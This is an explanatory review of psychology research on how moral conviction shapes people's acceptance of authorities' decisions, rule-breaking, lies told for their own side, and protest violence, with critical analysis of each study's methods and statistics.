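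One argument favors Skitka and Mullen. If both links were strong, opinions from before the decision should predict judgments of the outcome in a regression that omits the later rating of procedure, because the coefficient would include the indirect effect. Finding little or no relationship suggests that at least one link is weak. Given the sample size, this result cannot rule out a small effect, and it does not test the influence of procedures that people first saw on the day of the decision.

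The Elián data therefore support the fairly narrow claim that a good reputation built up in advance does little to reconcile people to a result they consider morally wrong. The survey could not show whether people would have been less angry if two unarmed social workers had collected the boy.

### An experiment that varies both

Experimenters can avoid the problem of timing by randomly assigning what people learn about an authority's procedures. Alam and Rai (2025) did this in a series of online experiments reported in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*. In the experiments, a man named John uses a megaphone to protest in a public park, and the police punish him with a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. Some participants read that he was protesting against government corruption, and others that he was protesting against laws banning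 animal cruelty because he thought people should be free to treat their animals as they liked.

In two of the experiments, participants also learned that the police department was either widely respected for its transparency and fairness or often criticized for corruption and bias. They then rated the department's legitimacy and their willingness to obey it on seven-point scales. The first of these experiments had 608 participants. The second had 272, all of whom had a criminal record.

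| Participants and rating | Effect of punishing the corruption protest instead of the animal protest | Effect of a fair reputation instead of a corrupt one |
|---|---|---|
| General sample: legitimacy | −1.10 | +0.62 |
| General sample: willingness to obey | −0.54 | None (p = .95) |
| People with criminal records: legitimacy | −1.19 | +0.80 |
| People with criminal records: willingness to obey | −0.93 | No significant effect (p = .15) |

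These results give some support to each side in the earlier dispute. As Napier and Tyler would expect, a reputation for fairness made the police seem more legitimate, and it did so about equally whether or not participants sympathized with John's cause. But it did not make people more willing to obey, while sympathy with the punished man made them less willing. In another experiment, with 414 participants, Alam and Rai asked about a new rule unrelated to protest, which closed a park at eight. Those who had read about the corruption protest were again less willing to comply, but the gap was only 0.45 points. Their average was still 5.48 out of 7, which suggests that most of them would follow the rule.

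Alam and Rai conclude that punishing an act people agree with makes the police seem less legitimate, which in turn makes people less willing to obey. Their data give some reason to doubt the second step. In the general sample, each extra point of legitimacy went with about half a point more willingness to obey. A fair reputation raised legitimacy by 0.62 points, so it should have raised willingness by about 0.3 if legitimacy were the cause, but it had no effect on willingness. Irritation at the police could also have lowered both ratings, since participants gave them together after reading the story. Ratings of procedure taken after a raid have the same weakness.

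These experiments also did not measure moral conviction. In the last one, with 517 participants, the researchers deliberately chose a minor issue, littering. John hands out fliers without a permit, either against littering or in favor of the freedom to litter. Participants rated the police as less legitimate when they punished the anti-littering fliers (3.36 compared with 4.50), a gap as large as the one over corruption and animal cruelty. If mild moral preferences have as much effect as strong ones, moral conviction may not be why a decision's content outweighs the procedure. But a $500 fine for asking people not to litter is strange enough to make participants doubt the police, whatever their views on litter.

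### Anger at the wrong result

The dispute over timing doesn't explain why people like Maria change their view of the procedure. If she had no complaints about it in April but many in May, either something about the result or the raid itself must have changed her mind. *Exploring the psychological underpinnings of the moral mandate effect* (Mullen and Skitka, 2006) tested three possible explanations in two studies.

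People who dislike an outcome may go looking for flaws in the procedure that led to it. Maria, for example, reads up on the search warrant and finds something wrong with it, though she would never have checked if the government had let Elián stay. This is motivated reasoning, and if it occurs, people whose side lost should find more faults in the same procedure than people whose side won.

Alternatively, people may take sides. On this explanation, Maria identifies with the Miami relatives because they share her view, and she thinks it fair when people on her side get what they want and unfair when they don't. Her judgment depends on how close she feels to each party.

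Or she may simply be angry because the result offends her sense of right and wrong. Her anger then affects how she judges everything connected with it, including a procedure she has not examined. Mullen and Skitka's results supported this explanation. A 2008 review by Skitka and colleagues also gives emotion an important role in how people judge a decision and how legitimate they consider the authority afterward.

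The studies used hypothetical legal decisions, and anger over an imagined verdict is likely to be milder and shorter than anger over a boy taken from a house down the street. Anger is also hard to separate from the search for flaws, since angry people often look for someone to blame. Mayer and colleagues found that people do seem to find flaws in the process when an outcome violates their identity. A summary from Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, describes this as a need to discredit the process.

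Editorial writers responded in a similar way to the acquittal of the officers who beat Rodney King. Mullen and Skitka (2006), in *When Outcomes Prompt Criticism of Procedures*, compared editorials from before and after the verdict. The writers brought up the trial's procedures only after the verdict, although they had possible grounds for concern earlier, and they also mentioned racism more often afterward. Anger or a search for flaws would explain this. But the writers, like the students who rated Smith's trial lower after a wrong verdict, may have been reasoning sensibly.

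Anger can explain why people turn against an authority whose decision they think is wrong, but it is less useful for explaining why they forgive a bad procedure when they approve of the result. Tom, who approved of the raid, was not angry about the outcome. At most, his satisfaction kept him from feeling the anger he might have felt at the sight of the guns. People who excuse a lie or a killing that helps their side are usually in Tom's position rather than Maria's.

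## Court rulings that offend conviction, and a stolen pen

People who think a court has made an immoral decision may reject only that decision. They may also lose trust in the court and doubt its other rulings. Or they may feel less bound by rules in general, including rules unrelated to the case. Each reaction needs separate evidence, because someone can reject a ruling and still trust the court, or lose trust in the court and still obey traffic laws.

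### The Supreme Court and assisted suicide

Oregon voters twice approved a law that allows doctors to help terminally ill patients end their lives, and it took effect in 1997. In 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft tried to stop the practice by declaring that it was not a "legitimate medical purpose" under federal drug law, which meant that doctors who prescribed lethal drugs risked civil or criminal penalties. In 2006, as the Pew Research Center explains, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Gonzales v. Oregon* that Ashcroft had gone beyond the powers Congress gave him, so Oregon kept its law.

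Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) used the case as a natural experiment. They planned to question a nationally representative sample and extra participants from Oregon repeatedly, according to a summary of their grant on Grantome, a database of research funding. Before the ruling, they measured how legitimate and fair people considered the Court. Afterward, they measured how fair the same people considered the ruling and whether they accepted it.

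Skitka and colleagues report that moral conviction about assisted suicide predicted people's reactions to the ruling better than their earlier opinion of the Court did. Opponents with strong convictions thought the ruling unfair and not binding, however legitimate they had considered the Court beforehand. Supporters with strong convictions thought it fair and binding.

The survey avoids one weakness of the Elián González study. People who rated the government in early April 2000 could not have foreseen an armed raid. The Supreme Court, however, decided the Oregon case in its usual way, with written arguments, a hearing and published reasons, so people who rated it in advance were rating roughly the procedure it went on to use. The result is also more telling because the justices had to decide who had the power to regulate assisted suicide rather than whether it was right. A person could oppose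 the practice and still agree that Ashcroft had overstepped. But many participants probably knew little about that argument and took the ruling as a vote for or against assisted suicide.

The comparison between conviction and trust was not quite even. The researchers asked about conviction on this particular issue but about trust in the Court in general, and a specific question usually predicts a specific judgment better. Whether someone likes fish, for example, predicts their opinion of a restaurant's grilled trout better than their overall opinion of the restaurant does. Refusing to accept the ruling also had no consequences for its opponents, since an opponent in Ohio, for instance, had no new law to obey or break.

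Skitka and colleagues report that the effect of moral conviction was independent of how far people held the same attitude as a religious conviction. In a nationally representative sample of 727 adults, people with stronger moral convictions reported less trust in the Supreme Court to make the right decision about assisted suicide, while more religious people reported more. Both relationships were small. A difference of one standard deviation in moral conviction or religiosity went with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in trust. But the results suggest that some of the distrust comes before any offending decision. This distrust is mild, since a person may doubt that judges will get the answer right and still believe that judges should decide.

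In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that laws against same-sex marriage were unconstitutional. Brittany Hanson, Skitka and Daniel Wisneski repeated the Oregon survey around that ruling, and the findings held. They presented the replication at a conference in 2016, and Skitka's review gives no figures for it. The replication matters because the Court struck down state laws this time, whereas in the Oregon case it had protected one. However, both rulings mainly disappointed religious conservatives, so neither survey could show how liberals react when they lose.

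Like the Elián survey, these two studies could each measure reactions to only one outcome. Alam and Rai describe an earlier national survey experiment that varied the outcome. Participants imagined that the Supreme Court had either upheld legal abortion or overturned it, and the experimenters also varied whether people could express their views. Having a say made the Court seem more legitimate only to people with weak moral convictions about abortion. People with strong convictions judged the Court's legitimacy mainly by whether it had ruled their way.

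### Losing trust in the Court itself

Political scientists distinguish approval of what a court does (specific support) from loyalty to the court as an institution (diffuse support). Someone may be furious about a ruling and still oppose weakening the judges' independence. Gibson, the political scientist whose earlier survey Tyler and Rasinski had reanalyzed, tested how a ruling affects each kind of support. He asked people for their views on the Court and on abortion, told them about an imaginary decision that either legalized or outlawed nearly all abortions nationwide, and then asked about the Court again. An unwanted decision changed approval significantly but had little effect on loyalty.

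A real decision, *Dobbs* (2022), did far more damage. It ended the constitutional right to abortion, and early evidence showed a sharp drop in the Court's legitimacy. Gibson notes in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger* that this evidence came from a single survey taken shortly after the decision, so nobody knew whether the drop would last. It did last, and support was lowest in the final survey of six conducted between July 2020 and October 2023. In that survey, 46% of respondents gave no supportive answer to any of six questions about the Court, such as whether it should become less independent, and only 7% gave supportive answers to all six.

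Gibson argues that people have a reserve of goodwill toward the Court, which one disappointment rarely exhausts. But disappointments add up, and a momentous ruling can then push people to reconsider their loyalty. The surveys fit this account. In 2020, people who disliked the Court's decisions were only slightly less loyal to it than people who liked them. By 2023 the gap was much wider, largely because dissatisfied people had withdrawn their support.

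*Dobbs* came in the same years as scandals involving justices and leaks of draft opinions, which Gibson lists among the events that can change people's loyalty to the Court. His experiment also divided people by their position on abortion, not by whether they saw it as a matter of right and wrong, so it can't show whether people with moral convictions lose faith in a court faster than others who are just as disappointed.

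### A verdict and a borrowed pen

The grant for the Oregon survey was also meant to test whether rulings that offend people's convictions make them less willing to obey unrelated laws. Skitka's review reports no such result from the survey, but the same grant helped pay for an experiment by Mullen and Nadler that looked at what people did as well as what they said. Janice Nadler, a law professor, had found in 2005 that people who thought a law unjust said they were more willing to break other laws, for example by petty theft. Because saying so on a questionnaire carries no risk, she and Mullen gave students a chance to steal something.

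The experiment went as follows:

1. A week beforehand, students answered questions about abortion. Mullen and Nadler counted those who moderately or strongly supported legal abortion, and who scored near the top of a scale of moral conviction, as having a pro-choice moral mandate.
2. The students came to a classroom in groups of 20 to 50 and found a pen and an envelope of materials at each seat.
3. They read a newspaper article about a doctor on trial for an allegedly unlawful late-term abortion. The researchers decided at random whether the jury convicted or acquitted him, and whether the trial was proper. In the improper trial, opponents of the doctor's position on abortion packed the jury, the prosecutor broke a gag order, and the judge stopped the doctor from making a closing statement.
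4. The students rated the verdict and completed two unrelated studies.
5. At the end, the researchers told them to put their pens in one labeled box and their envelopes in another. The pens carried numbers in ink that showed only under ultraviolet light, so the researchers could tell which ones were missing.

Mullen and Nadler analyzed data from 115 of the 137 students who took part. They dropped 20 who had a pro-life mandate, because there were too few to fill every version of the experiment, and two who misremembered the verdict.

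The ratings resembled those in earlier studies. On a scale from −3 to +3, students with a pro-choice mandate rated their willingness to accept the verdict at 2.07 after an acquittal and −0.58 after a conviction. The other students' ratings were 0.74 and 0.21. Mullen and Nadler report the missing pens as percentages, so the table gives the counts that reproduce those percentages and their test statistics.

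| Students who took the pen | After an acquittal | After a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice moral mandate | 0% (0 of 28) | 25% (3 of 12) |
| No moral mandate | 15% (7 of 47) | 4% (1 of 28) |

The effect of the verdict differed significantly between students with and without a mandate (Z = 2.36, p = .018). After a conviction, those with a mandate took more pens than the others (χ² = 4.29, p = .038), and after an acquittal they took fewer (χ² = 4.60, p = .032). Whether the trial had been proper made no significant difference.

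This is one of the field's few results about behavior. Most researchers ask people to rate fairness or predict what they would do, and participants may answer as they think a principled person should. These students had been told to return the pens, and some kept them, not knowing that anyone was counting.

### What eleven missing pens can show

Only eleven pens went missing, and the main finding depends on three of them. The researchers assigned the verdict at random but could not assign moral mandates, so the safest comparison is between students with a mandate who read about a conviction and those who read about an acquittal. Three of the 12 in the first group took the pen, and none of the 28 in the second did. An exact test, suited to such small numbers, gives p = .02, but p would be .08 if one of the three had just forgotten to hand in the pen. The true rate of pen taking among students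 with a mandate whose side lost could plausibly be between about 5% and 57%.

The students without a mandate are also hard to explain. They took eight of the eleven pens, seven of them after an acquittal that was supposed to mean little to them. Mullen and Nadler suggest that a welcome verdict made the students with a mandate more law-abiding, which would account for the zero in the table. That doesn't explain why the students without a mandate took pens more often after an acquittal than after a conviction, though this difference could easily be chance. If students generally take pens at the 11% rate of those without a mandate, three or more students in a group of twelve would take one about one time in eight.

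Some students may have taken the pen by accident, since people often pocket pens without thinking, and those who were upset about the verdict may have been more absent-minded. Mullen and Nadler reduced this problem by giving clear instructions and by counting pens left anywhere in the room as returned, but they could not tell whether a student who kept a pen meant to.

If students did take the pens deliberately, the reason is uncertain. Mullen and Nadler suggest that a wrong verdict makes the authorities seem less legitimate, so following rules in general feels less important. They also suggest that reading about one moral violation reminds people how common violations are, which makes a small one of their own seem normal. The experiment did not test either idea. Each extra point of anger on a five-point scale was associated with about a third higher odds of taking the pen, but the association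 was not significant (p = .34), and eleven pens are too few to distinguish a real effect of that size from none.

The experiment also does not separate moral conviction from attitude strength. Students with a mandate supported legal abortion at least moderately, while the comparison group included students who were undecided or cared little. A student with a strong but nonmoral opinion might have reacted just as much to the verdict. An improper trial did not significantly lower ratings of the verdict even among students without a mandate, who should care most about procedure on Skitka's account.

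Keeping the pen also did nothing for the convicted doctor or for abortion rights. The pen belonged to the researchers, who had no part in the verdict. The experiment tested whether people respect unrelated rules less after a ruling offends their moral convictions, so it has little bearing on whether people will steal or break other rules to advance a cause.

### Cheating on a coin toss

Mullen and Nadler ran a second experiment online with 106 adults aged 18 to 70. Some wrote about a time when another person's immoral act made them angry, some about a time when they got angry because they could not finish a task, and some about a typical Tuesday. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and reported the result. Reporting tails let them earn up to $2 in a trivia game, while reporting heads earned them nothing extra. No one could check an individual toss, but a group of honest people should report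 tails about half the time.

Among people who had recalled an immoral act, 76% reported tails, compared with 63% of those who had recalled a frustrating task and 61% of those who had described a Tuesday. Only the 76% differed significantly from an even split. If the coins were fair, about half of the people who tossed heads after recalling an immoral act lied about it, as did about a fifth of those who tossed heads after describing a Tuesday.

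The groups did not differ reliably enough to support Mullen and Nadler's conclusion that moral violations, and not just anger, lead to cheating. The percentages correspond to 19 of 25 people, 24 of 38 and 26 of 43. Comparing the 76% with the 62% in the other two groups combined gives p = .19, so the gap may be due to chance. The check on anger is also weak, because people rated their mood only after the trivia game, when any anger may have passed. The experiment did not measure moral conviction, and the immoral acts people recalled did not have to involve a court or any other authority.

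### Obeying the police after an unwelcome punishment

Studies of whether people say they would obey have much larger samples. The table shows seven-point ratings from three of Alam and Rai's five 2025 experiments. The first number in each pair is the rating when the police punished John for a cause most people share (opposing corruption or littering), and the second is the rating when the cause was one most people reject. The experiment with 517 adults also varied the police's reputation, so its figures are averages across the fair and corrupt departments.

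| Experiment | Legitimacy of the police | Willingness to obey |
|---|---|---|
| 528 adults, asked about police orders in general | 3.15 and 4.50 | 4.78 and 5.49 |
| 414 adults, asked about new park closing hours | 2.95 and 4.35 | 5.48 and 5.93 |
| 517 adults, asked about orders in general after John hands out fliers | 3.36 and 4.50 | 4.60 and 5.12 |

In each experiment, the cause affected how legitimate the police seemed much more than it affected people's willingness to obey them. The park experiment had the largest gap in legitimacy and the smallest in willingness to obey. Alam and Rai designed it because participants in the first experiment might have pictured different laws. Someone who has just read about police punishing a protest against corruption, for example, may expect more orders of that kind. With the same harmless rule for everyone, the gap in willingness to obey fell from 0.71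 to 0.45 points. Part of the reluctance in the first experiment may therefore have been about unjust orders that people imagined, rather than the law as a whole.

Alam and Rai interpret the gaps as a loss of legitimacy when the police punish something people agree with. But the police could also gain legitimacy when they punish something people oppose. People may have thought better of the police for fining a man who wanted to be free to mistreat animals, and that alone would produce a gap. No group read about police who had punished nobody, or who had punished an act that participants had no opinion about, so the results don't show how much each effect contributed.

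Alam and Rai point out two other problems with their first two experiments. The story was about a protest against government corruption, which may have suggested to participants that the local police were corrupt too. Participants also read that most people in the park supported the protest, so they may have gone along with the majority. The experiment with the fliers removed both problems, and the gap in willingness to obey was still 0.52 points.

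These answers all concern an imaginary police department. Alam and Rai did not observe anyone breaking a rule, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to study behavior. In the first experiment, they asked participants how willing they would be to do what John had done. Those who read about the protest against corruption mostly did not think he had done anything wrong, yet their average willingness to do the same was only 2.76 out of 7.

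## Lying for a cause the listener shares

Lying for a cause can help it by persuading people or raising money, unlike keeping a borrowed pen. People's reactions to such lies are therefore better evidence of whether they accept illegitimate means for their own side.

In 2012, Mike Daisey performed parts of a popular monologue about Foxconn, a Chinese factory that made Apple products, on the radio show *This American Life*. He described armed guards at the gate, workers as young as 12, and workers whose hands shook from exposure to a neurotoxin. The producers later discovered that he had made up several details. When the host confronted him, Daisey refused to admit that he had lied and said the monologue was justified because it made people care about the workers. Allison Mueller, then a doctoral student in psychology, and Linda Skitka modeled an experiment on the case to test whether listeners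 accept this kind of defense. They describe both the case and the experiment on the website Science Trends.

### A speech for Planned Parenthood

Mueller and Skitka published the experiment in 2018 as *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots*. Participants read a monologue in favor of federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an organization that provides contraception, abortions and other reproductive health care. They believed it had aired on public radio and been downloaded thousands of times. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of participants that several fact-checking organizations had found the monologue true, and told the others that these organizations had found it false. Participants rated the speaker's moral character and how justified the speaker was in delivering the monologue. They also reported their position on the funding and how much moral conviction they felt about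 it.

Supporters of the funding were more accepting of the false monologue if they had strong moral convictions about the issue. Opponents condemned the speaker more, whether the fact-checkers had found the monologue true or false. Participants on both sides valued honesty. Neither Mueller and Skitka's account nor the press release from their university, UIC (*Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*), reports the number of participants or the size of any effect.

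The two accounts also disagree about when the researchers measured moral conviction. Mueller and Skitka write that they measured it before participants read the monologue, while UIC says it was after participants had rated the speaker. The order matters because someone who has just defended a liar may explain this by calling the issue deeply moral.

It is also somewhat unclear what supporters were excusing, because they rated how justified the speaker was in "delivering the monologue." A person may think the speaker was right to defend Planned Parenthood on the radio but wrong to use false claims, and the rating combines both judgments.

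Strongly convinced supporters may also have liked the monologue more to begin with. Suppose they rate the speaker 6 out of 7 when the monologue is true and 5 when it is false, while lukewarm supporters give ratings of 5 and 4. The convinced supporters rate the lying speaker higher, but the lie lowers both groups' ratings by one point. To show that conviction makes people more forgiving, the researchers would need to find that the lie lowers ratings less among convinced supporters. Neither account includes that comparison.

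The opponents' reaction is ambiguous in a similar way. Someone who believes the funding is deeply wrong may think nobody is justified in promoting it, even with accurate facts. That explanation works less well for their judgments of the speaker's character, since an honest person can argue for a bad policy. If these opponents gave the speaker no credit for telling the truth, an advocate gains little with them by being accurate.

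Skitka's later claim about "nearly any means" rests partly on this experiment. She was more cautious in the press release, where she said that people are uncomfortable excusing "heinous crimes" committed for a moral cause but are comparatively tolerant of lying.

### Missing a lie, approving of it or forgiving it

Supporters may excuse a false speech for any of three reasons. They may not believe it is false, perhaps because they distrust the fact-checkers. They may know it is false and see nothing wrong with lying for a good cause. Or they may still think lying is wrong but go easier on someone who lies for their side.

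Participants on both sides valued honesty, so they probably did not think lying was generally acceptable. But it is hard to tell from the experiment whether they forgave a lie or doubted that it was one. Fact-checkers can establish only that a claim is false, and a speaker who believes a false claim is mistaken rather than lying.

Galak and Critcher, in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, dealt with this problem by asking about each possibility separately. In four similar experiments with a total of 1,839 Americans, participants read a mock newspaper web page reporting that Steve Wooley, an invented state politician, had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers. The researchers randomly made him a Republican or a Democrat. Participants then rated, on scales from −3 to +3, how likely the claim was to be true, how likely Wooley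 was to believe it, and how justifiable it was for him to make it.

People were more lenient toward an ally partly because they doubted that he had lied. On average, they rated Wooley's claim about 1.2 points more likely to be true if he was on their side, and they were somewhat more likely to think he believed it. Galak and Critcher then controlled for both answers to estimate how people would judge the claim if they agreed about whether it was false and whether Wooley knew it.

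| How justifiable the false claim was | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a Republican | −0.13 | −0.94 |
| Made by a Democrat | −0.75 | −0.22 |

People on both sides still judged their own politician less harshly, by about two-thirds of a point on average. Their ratings of him were close to zero, labeled "equally justifiable and unjustifiable", so they neither approved of the falsehood nor condemned it much. Without the controls, people rated their own side's falsehoods as slightly more justifiable than not. This uncontrolled result is the better guide to how a politician's supporters react in practice, because many of them also doubt that he said anything false.

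A single question about whether a claim is true measures belief only roughly, so disbelief could still explain some of the remaining gap. But Galak and Critcher report that the gap was similar regardless of whether participants thought the claim was true or thought Wooley believed it. This suggests that people do forgive allies for falsehoods they recognize.

How much people forgave their own side depended on the kind of falsehood. In two more experiments, with 746 participants, Wooley either made a false factual claim in support of a policy on guns or affirmative action, or made up a detail about his past that gave him a personal connection to the issue. People favored their own side more when the falsehood was about policy. In a later experiment, participants also showed less favoritism when the falsehood was meant to stop eligible voters from voting. People seem to be more forgiving of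 their own politicians when a falsehood promotes something their party openly stands for.

These results fit Mueller and Skitka's idea that people excuse lies for the sake of the cause, although Galak and Critcher measured political orientation rather than moral conviction. The results also show the pattern among both conservatives and liberals. The Planned Parenthood experiment could not show whether opponents of the funding would excuse a liar on their own side, because its monologue supported only one side.

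### When voters defend a false claim in moral terms

In *When Truth Trumps Facts*, Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024) used six online surveys to study the reasons voters give for defending false statements by politicians, including Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Voters from both parties often justified their own side's false statements in moral terms, even when they could have insisted that the facts were right. In their own summary of the research, Kim and colleagues quote a Democrat who defended a false statement by Biden about COVID-19 vaccination by saying it is sometimes "more important for a leader to send the right message".

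Davis, in *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements*, explains that voters cared more about objective evidence when judging politicians they disliked. In one survey, participants read a post in which Ocasio-Cortez claimed that police brutality was now a leading cause of death for young men across the United States. Rice Business reports that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that people should judge the post by whether it sent the right message about American priorities, rather than by evidence. On a seven-point scale where lower numbers favored the message, Democrats averaged 2.13 and Republicans 3.53. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, its midpoint was 4, so even Republicans leaned slightly toward the message.

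In 2021, the researchers also asked people who had voted for Trump in 2016 about his false claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. These voters tended to treat the claims as grounded in objective evidence. Belief mattered more than forgiveness in this case, because voters who thought Trump was telling the truth had no falsehood to excuse.

The researchers acknowledge that they measured these justifications in a new way and that their samples were not nationally representative. The surveys also do not show that moral conviction made voters more lenient, since voters may have come up with the moral reasons afterward.

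Group loyalty can produce similar leniency even when little is morally at stake. For a doctoral thesis, Joyner showed 262 supporters of five English Premier League soccer teams inaccurate posts about their own team. Their moral judgments of the posts favored the team even when they knew the posts were untrue, and these judgments helped explain why they were more willing to spread them. Presumably, few fans see a false story about their club as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. Studies of political partisans may therefore be measuring much the same loyalty, so they cannot confirm that moral conviction has its own effect. Mueller and Skitka's experiment is better evidence on that point because it compared people who were on the same side but differed in conviction.

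### What people mean by honesty

Participants who say they value honesty may not all mean the same thing by it. In *When liars are considered honest*, Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2025) distinguish honesty as accuracy from honesty as sincerity. A listener who cares mainly about sincerity could call Daisey honest because he really was upset about the workers, even after learning that he had made up some of his story. She would not see herself as forgiving a liar.

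*Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (Huttunen and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested the distinction in four experiments with 1,537 people in total in Britain and the United States. Participants took the perspective of a character who thought honesty meant either speaking one's mind or sticking to verifiable facts. They then read about an invented politician, Mr. Smith, who either told the truth or lied, for example by using fabricated data to support changes to parliament. In some versions he also violated democratic norms by being dishonest, inciting violence and trying to expand his power.

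Participants who took the sincerity perspective were more willing to accept these violations. But people were less tolerant of the violations when Smith lied than when he told the truth. Participants in these experiments shared no particular cause with him.

The effect of perspective is harder to interpret. Participants answered as an assigned character, so they may have reported what they thought that character would say. Smith's style also always matched the character's idea of honesty, so participants who took the sincerity perspective read about a politician who spoke his mind, while the others read about one who stuck to facts. Their answers could reflect the change in Smith as well as the change in perspective. Huttunen and Lewandowsky measured people's preference for evidence or intuition and, in the last experiment, their political orientation, but did not ask whether they held a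 moral conviction about any of Smith's goals.

### Telling the lie oneself

A person who excuses Daisey has not lied to anyone. Passing on a false story comes closer to lying. Decety and colleagues cite research in which both liberals and conservatives in the United States were more likely to share articles on highly moralized issues, such as immigration and racial equality, even when the information was false. But people who share a false article may believe it, in which case they are spreading misinformation without lying.

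In her master's thesis, *Licensed to Lie*, Mueller (2015) gave people a chance to tell lies themselves. She started from research on moral licensing, which suggests that people who recall their past good deeds feel entitled to do something wrong. Mueller expected that a strong moral conviction might work the same way. People who feel strongly about a good cause might think well of themselves for it, and then feel free to lie on its behalf.

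In the first of two studies, Mueller tempted participants to lie for a noble cause. Those who had received an ordinary moral license were more likely to lie, regardless of their moral conviction about the issue. In the second study, participants judged someone else who lied for a cause, and those who strongly moralized the position they shared with the liar were more willing to excuse her. This study closely resembles the Planned Parenthood experiment and may be the same one, so it should not count as independent support.

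People may be more reluctant to lie than to excuse a lie because a liar can get caught and has to live with having lied. The thesis did not test this explanation. Its abstract gives no sample sizes, so the first study may have been too small to detect a modest effect of conviction on lying. But that study tests whether conviction makes people dishonest more directly than ratings of Daisey or Wooley do, because its participants themselves had to decide whether to lie.

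## Violence at protests for one's own side

People with stronger moral convictions are more likely to vote, engage in activism and tolerate lies told for their side. A 2015 meta-analysis by Skitka and colleagues, covering 21 data sets, 40 issues and 39,085 cases, found that people with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate were more politically engaged, and that the link was equally strong on the left and the right. According to Skitka's 2021 review, the link also holds in studies that control for attitude strength, party loyalty, religious conviction or the belief that taking part will make a difference.

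The most likely explanation for the link between moral conviction and the intention to take part is that people feel they have to act, as Morgan's three studies of campus disputes suggested. Morgan also tested whether people wanted to advance their group's interests, expected to regret staying out, or expected to feel proud of joining in. Only pride explained any of the link, and only in one study, though later work by Skitka and colleagues found a role for both pride and regret. Other researchers found that people with stronger convictions feel they have less choice in decisions about the issue. All this evidence is correlational, so some people may have decided to join first and called it a duty afterward.

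A woman who feels obliged to oppose a war still has to decide how, and she could phone her senator or set fire to a recruiting office. She probably also believes that hurting people is wrong. *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence*, a study of lynching in Mexico, describes the view that this belief holds people back from violence. The study adds that a moral belief can influence a decision only if it is on the person's mind at the time. If conviction about a cause makes violence more acceptable, it must somehow weaken or outweigh the belief that hurting people is wrong.

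### Photographs of violence in a brain scanner

Workman, Yoder and Decety (2020), in *The Dark Side of Morality*, used brain scans to compare two explanations of how this might happen.

| Explanation | What moral conviction does | Brain activity it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker inhibition | People set aside the social rule against violence for the sake of a greater good, so they restrain themselves less | Less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people apply social rules |
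| Higher value | Violence for the cause, or the cause itself, seems more worthwhile | More activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which respond to rewards |

The researchers recruited 41 adults in the Chicago area. Because 34 were liberals, the researchers excluded the other seven. They also dropped two people who had moved too much in the scanner, which left 32 participants aged 18 to 38. Before the scan, participants gave their positions on 30 political issues and rated how far each position reflected their core moral beliefs.

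In the scanner, each trial went as follows:

1. For four seconds, participants saw the name of an issue with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which told them whether the protesters supported or opposed it.
2. For another four seconds, they saw a photograph of a violent protest.
3. They then had three seconds to rate the violence from 1 ("extremely inappropriate") to 7 ("extremely appropriate").

Each participant saw 60 photographs. Twenty supposedly showed violence for the participant's own side, and 20 showed violence for the other side. The remaining 20 were labeled only "RIOT", and the researchers left them out of the analysis. According to a University of Chicago news article, violence here meant physical assaults on people, not damage to property.

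The photographs came from real American protests, but the researchers removed signs and slogans and assigned the causes at random. The same photograph might be presented to one participant as an attack by supporters of abortion rights and to another as an attack by opponents. Differences in how participants reacted to the two sides are therefore unlikely to come from the pictures.

The scans fit the second explanation better. The more appropriate participants thought the violence was, the more active their ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex were, and this relationship was stronger for their own side's violence. Moral conviction about an issue had a similar relationship with activity in the ventral striatum. The amygdala is a region that responds when people see someone hurt. Participants who put more moral weight on the positions they agreed with had a weaker amygdala response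 to their own side's violence (a correlation of −0.49, p = .005).

Conviction was not significantly related to activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. That region was more active when participants saw violence for their own side than for the other side, which is hard to reconcile with weaker inhibition. Workman and colleagues acknowledge that their scans may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of conviction there.

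### What the ratings and the scans can show

The participants' ratings give much weaker support to the idea that conviction makes people accept violence. Workman and colleagues tested whether people who moralized their own side's positions more than the other side's also rated their own side's violence as more appropriate. The correlation was 0.12 (p = .52). With 32 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.24 and 0.45, so the result neither establishes a link nor rules one out. A graph in the paper shows that the most convinced participants were the most tolerant of their own side's violence and the least tolerant of the other side's, but the results section reports no test of this pattern.

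The paper nonetheless concludes that moral conviction "can license violence". That conclusion rests on the brain scans, which measure changes in blood flow, so researchers have to infer from the active regions what a person was probably thinking. This inference is risky when a region is active in many situations. Decety and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that the brain has no separate system for moral values. The same regions track the value of moral and nonmoral things, and respond to both good and bad outcomes.

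We therefore can't tell from activity in the ventral striatum whether a participant valued the assault in the photograph or the cause named a few seconds earlier. Workman and colleagues allowed for both possibilities in their hypotheses. Decety favored the first in the university's article, saying it was "almost as if the violence was a 'valuable' thing".

The experiment included no photographs of peaceful protests for the same causes, which would have helped to settle this. If a quiet march for abortion rights had produced as much activity as an assault, the violence would have added nothing. A later scanning study, described in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists link low self awareness to stronger brain reactions to moralized issues*, suggests that the concern is reasonable. In that study, 44 people looked at pairs of protest groups and chose the one they supported more. Moralized issues produced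 stronger brain reactions in people with low self-awareness, although the task did not involve judging violence.

The small sample is another serious limitation. Workman and colleagues aimed for 40 participants, enough to detect large effects, but ended up with 32. In a group this small, a statistically significant correlation, such as the one for the amygdala, is often larger than the true one. The study also provides no evidence about conservatives, and participants only rated what strangers had done.

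### Sabotage as a duty

Conviction may lead only some people to accept harmful tactics, depending on whether they think of their goals as duties or as hopes. Psychologists call a concern with duties and safety a prevention focus, and a concern with hopes and gains a promotion focus. A student with a prevention focus studies to avoid failing, while one with a promotion focus studies to get the best grade in the class.

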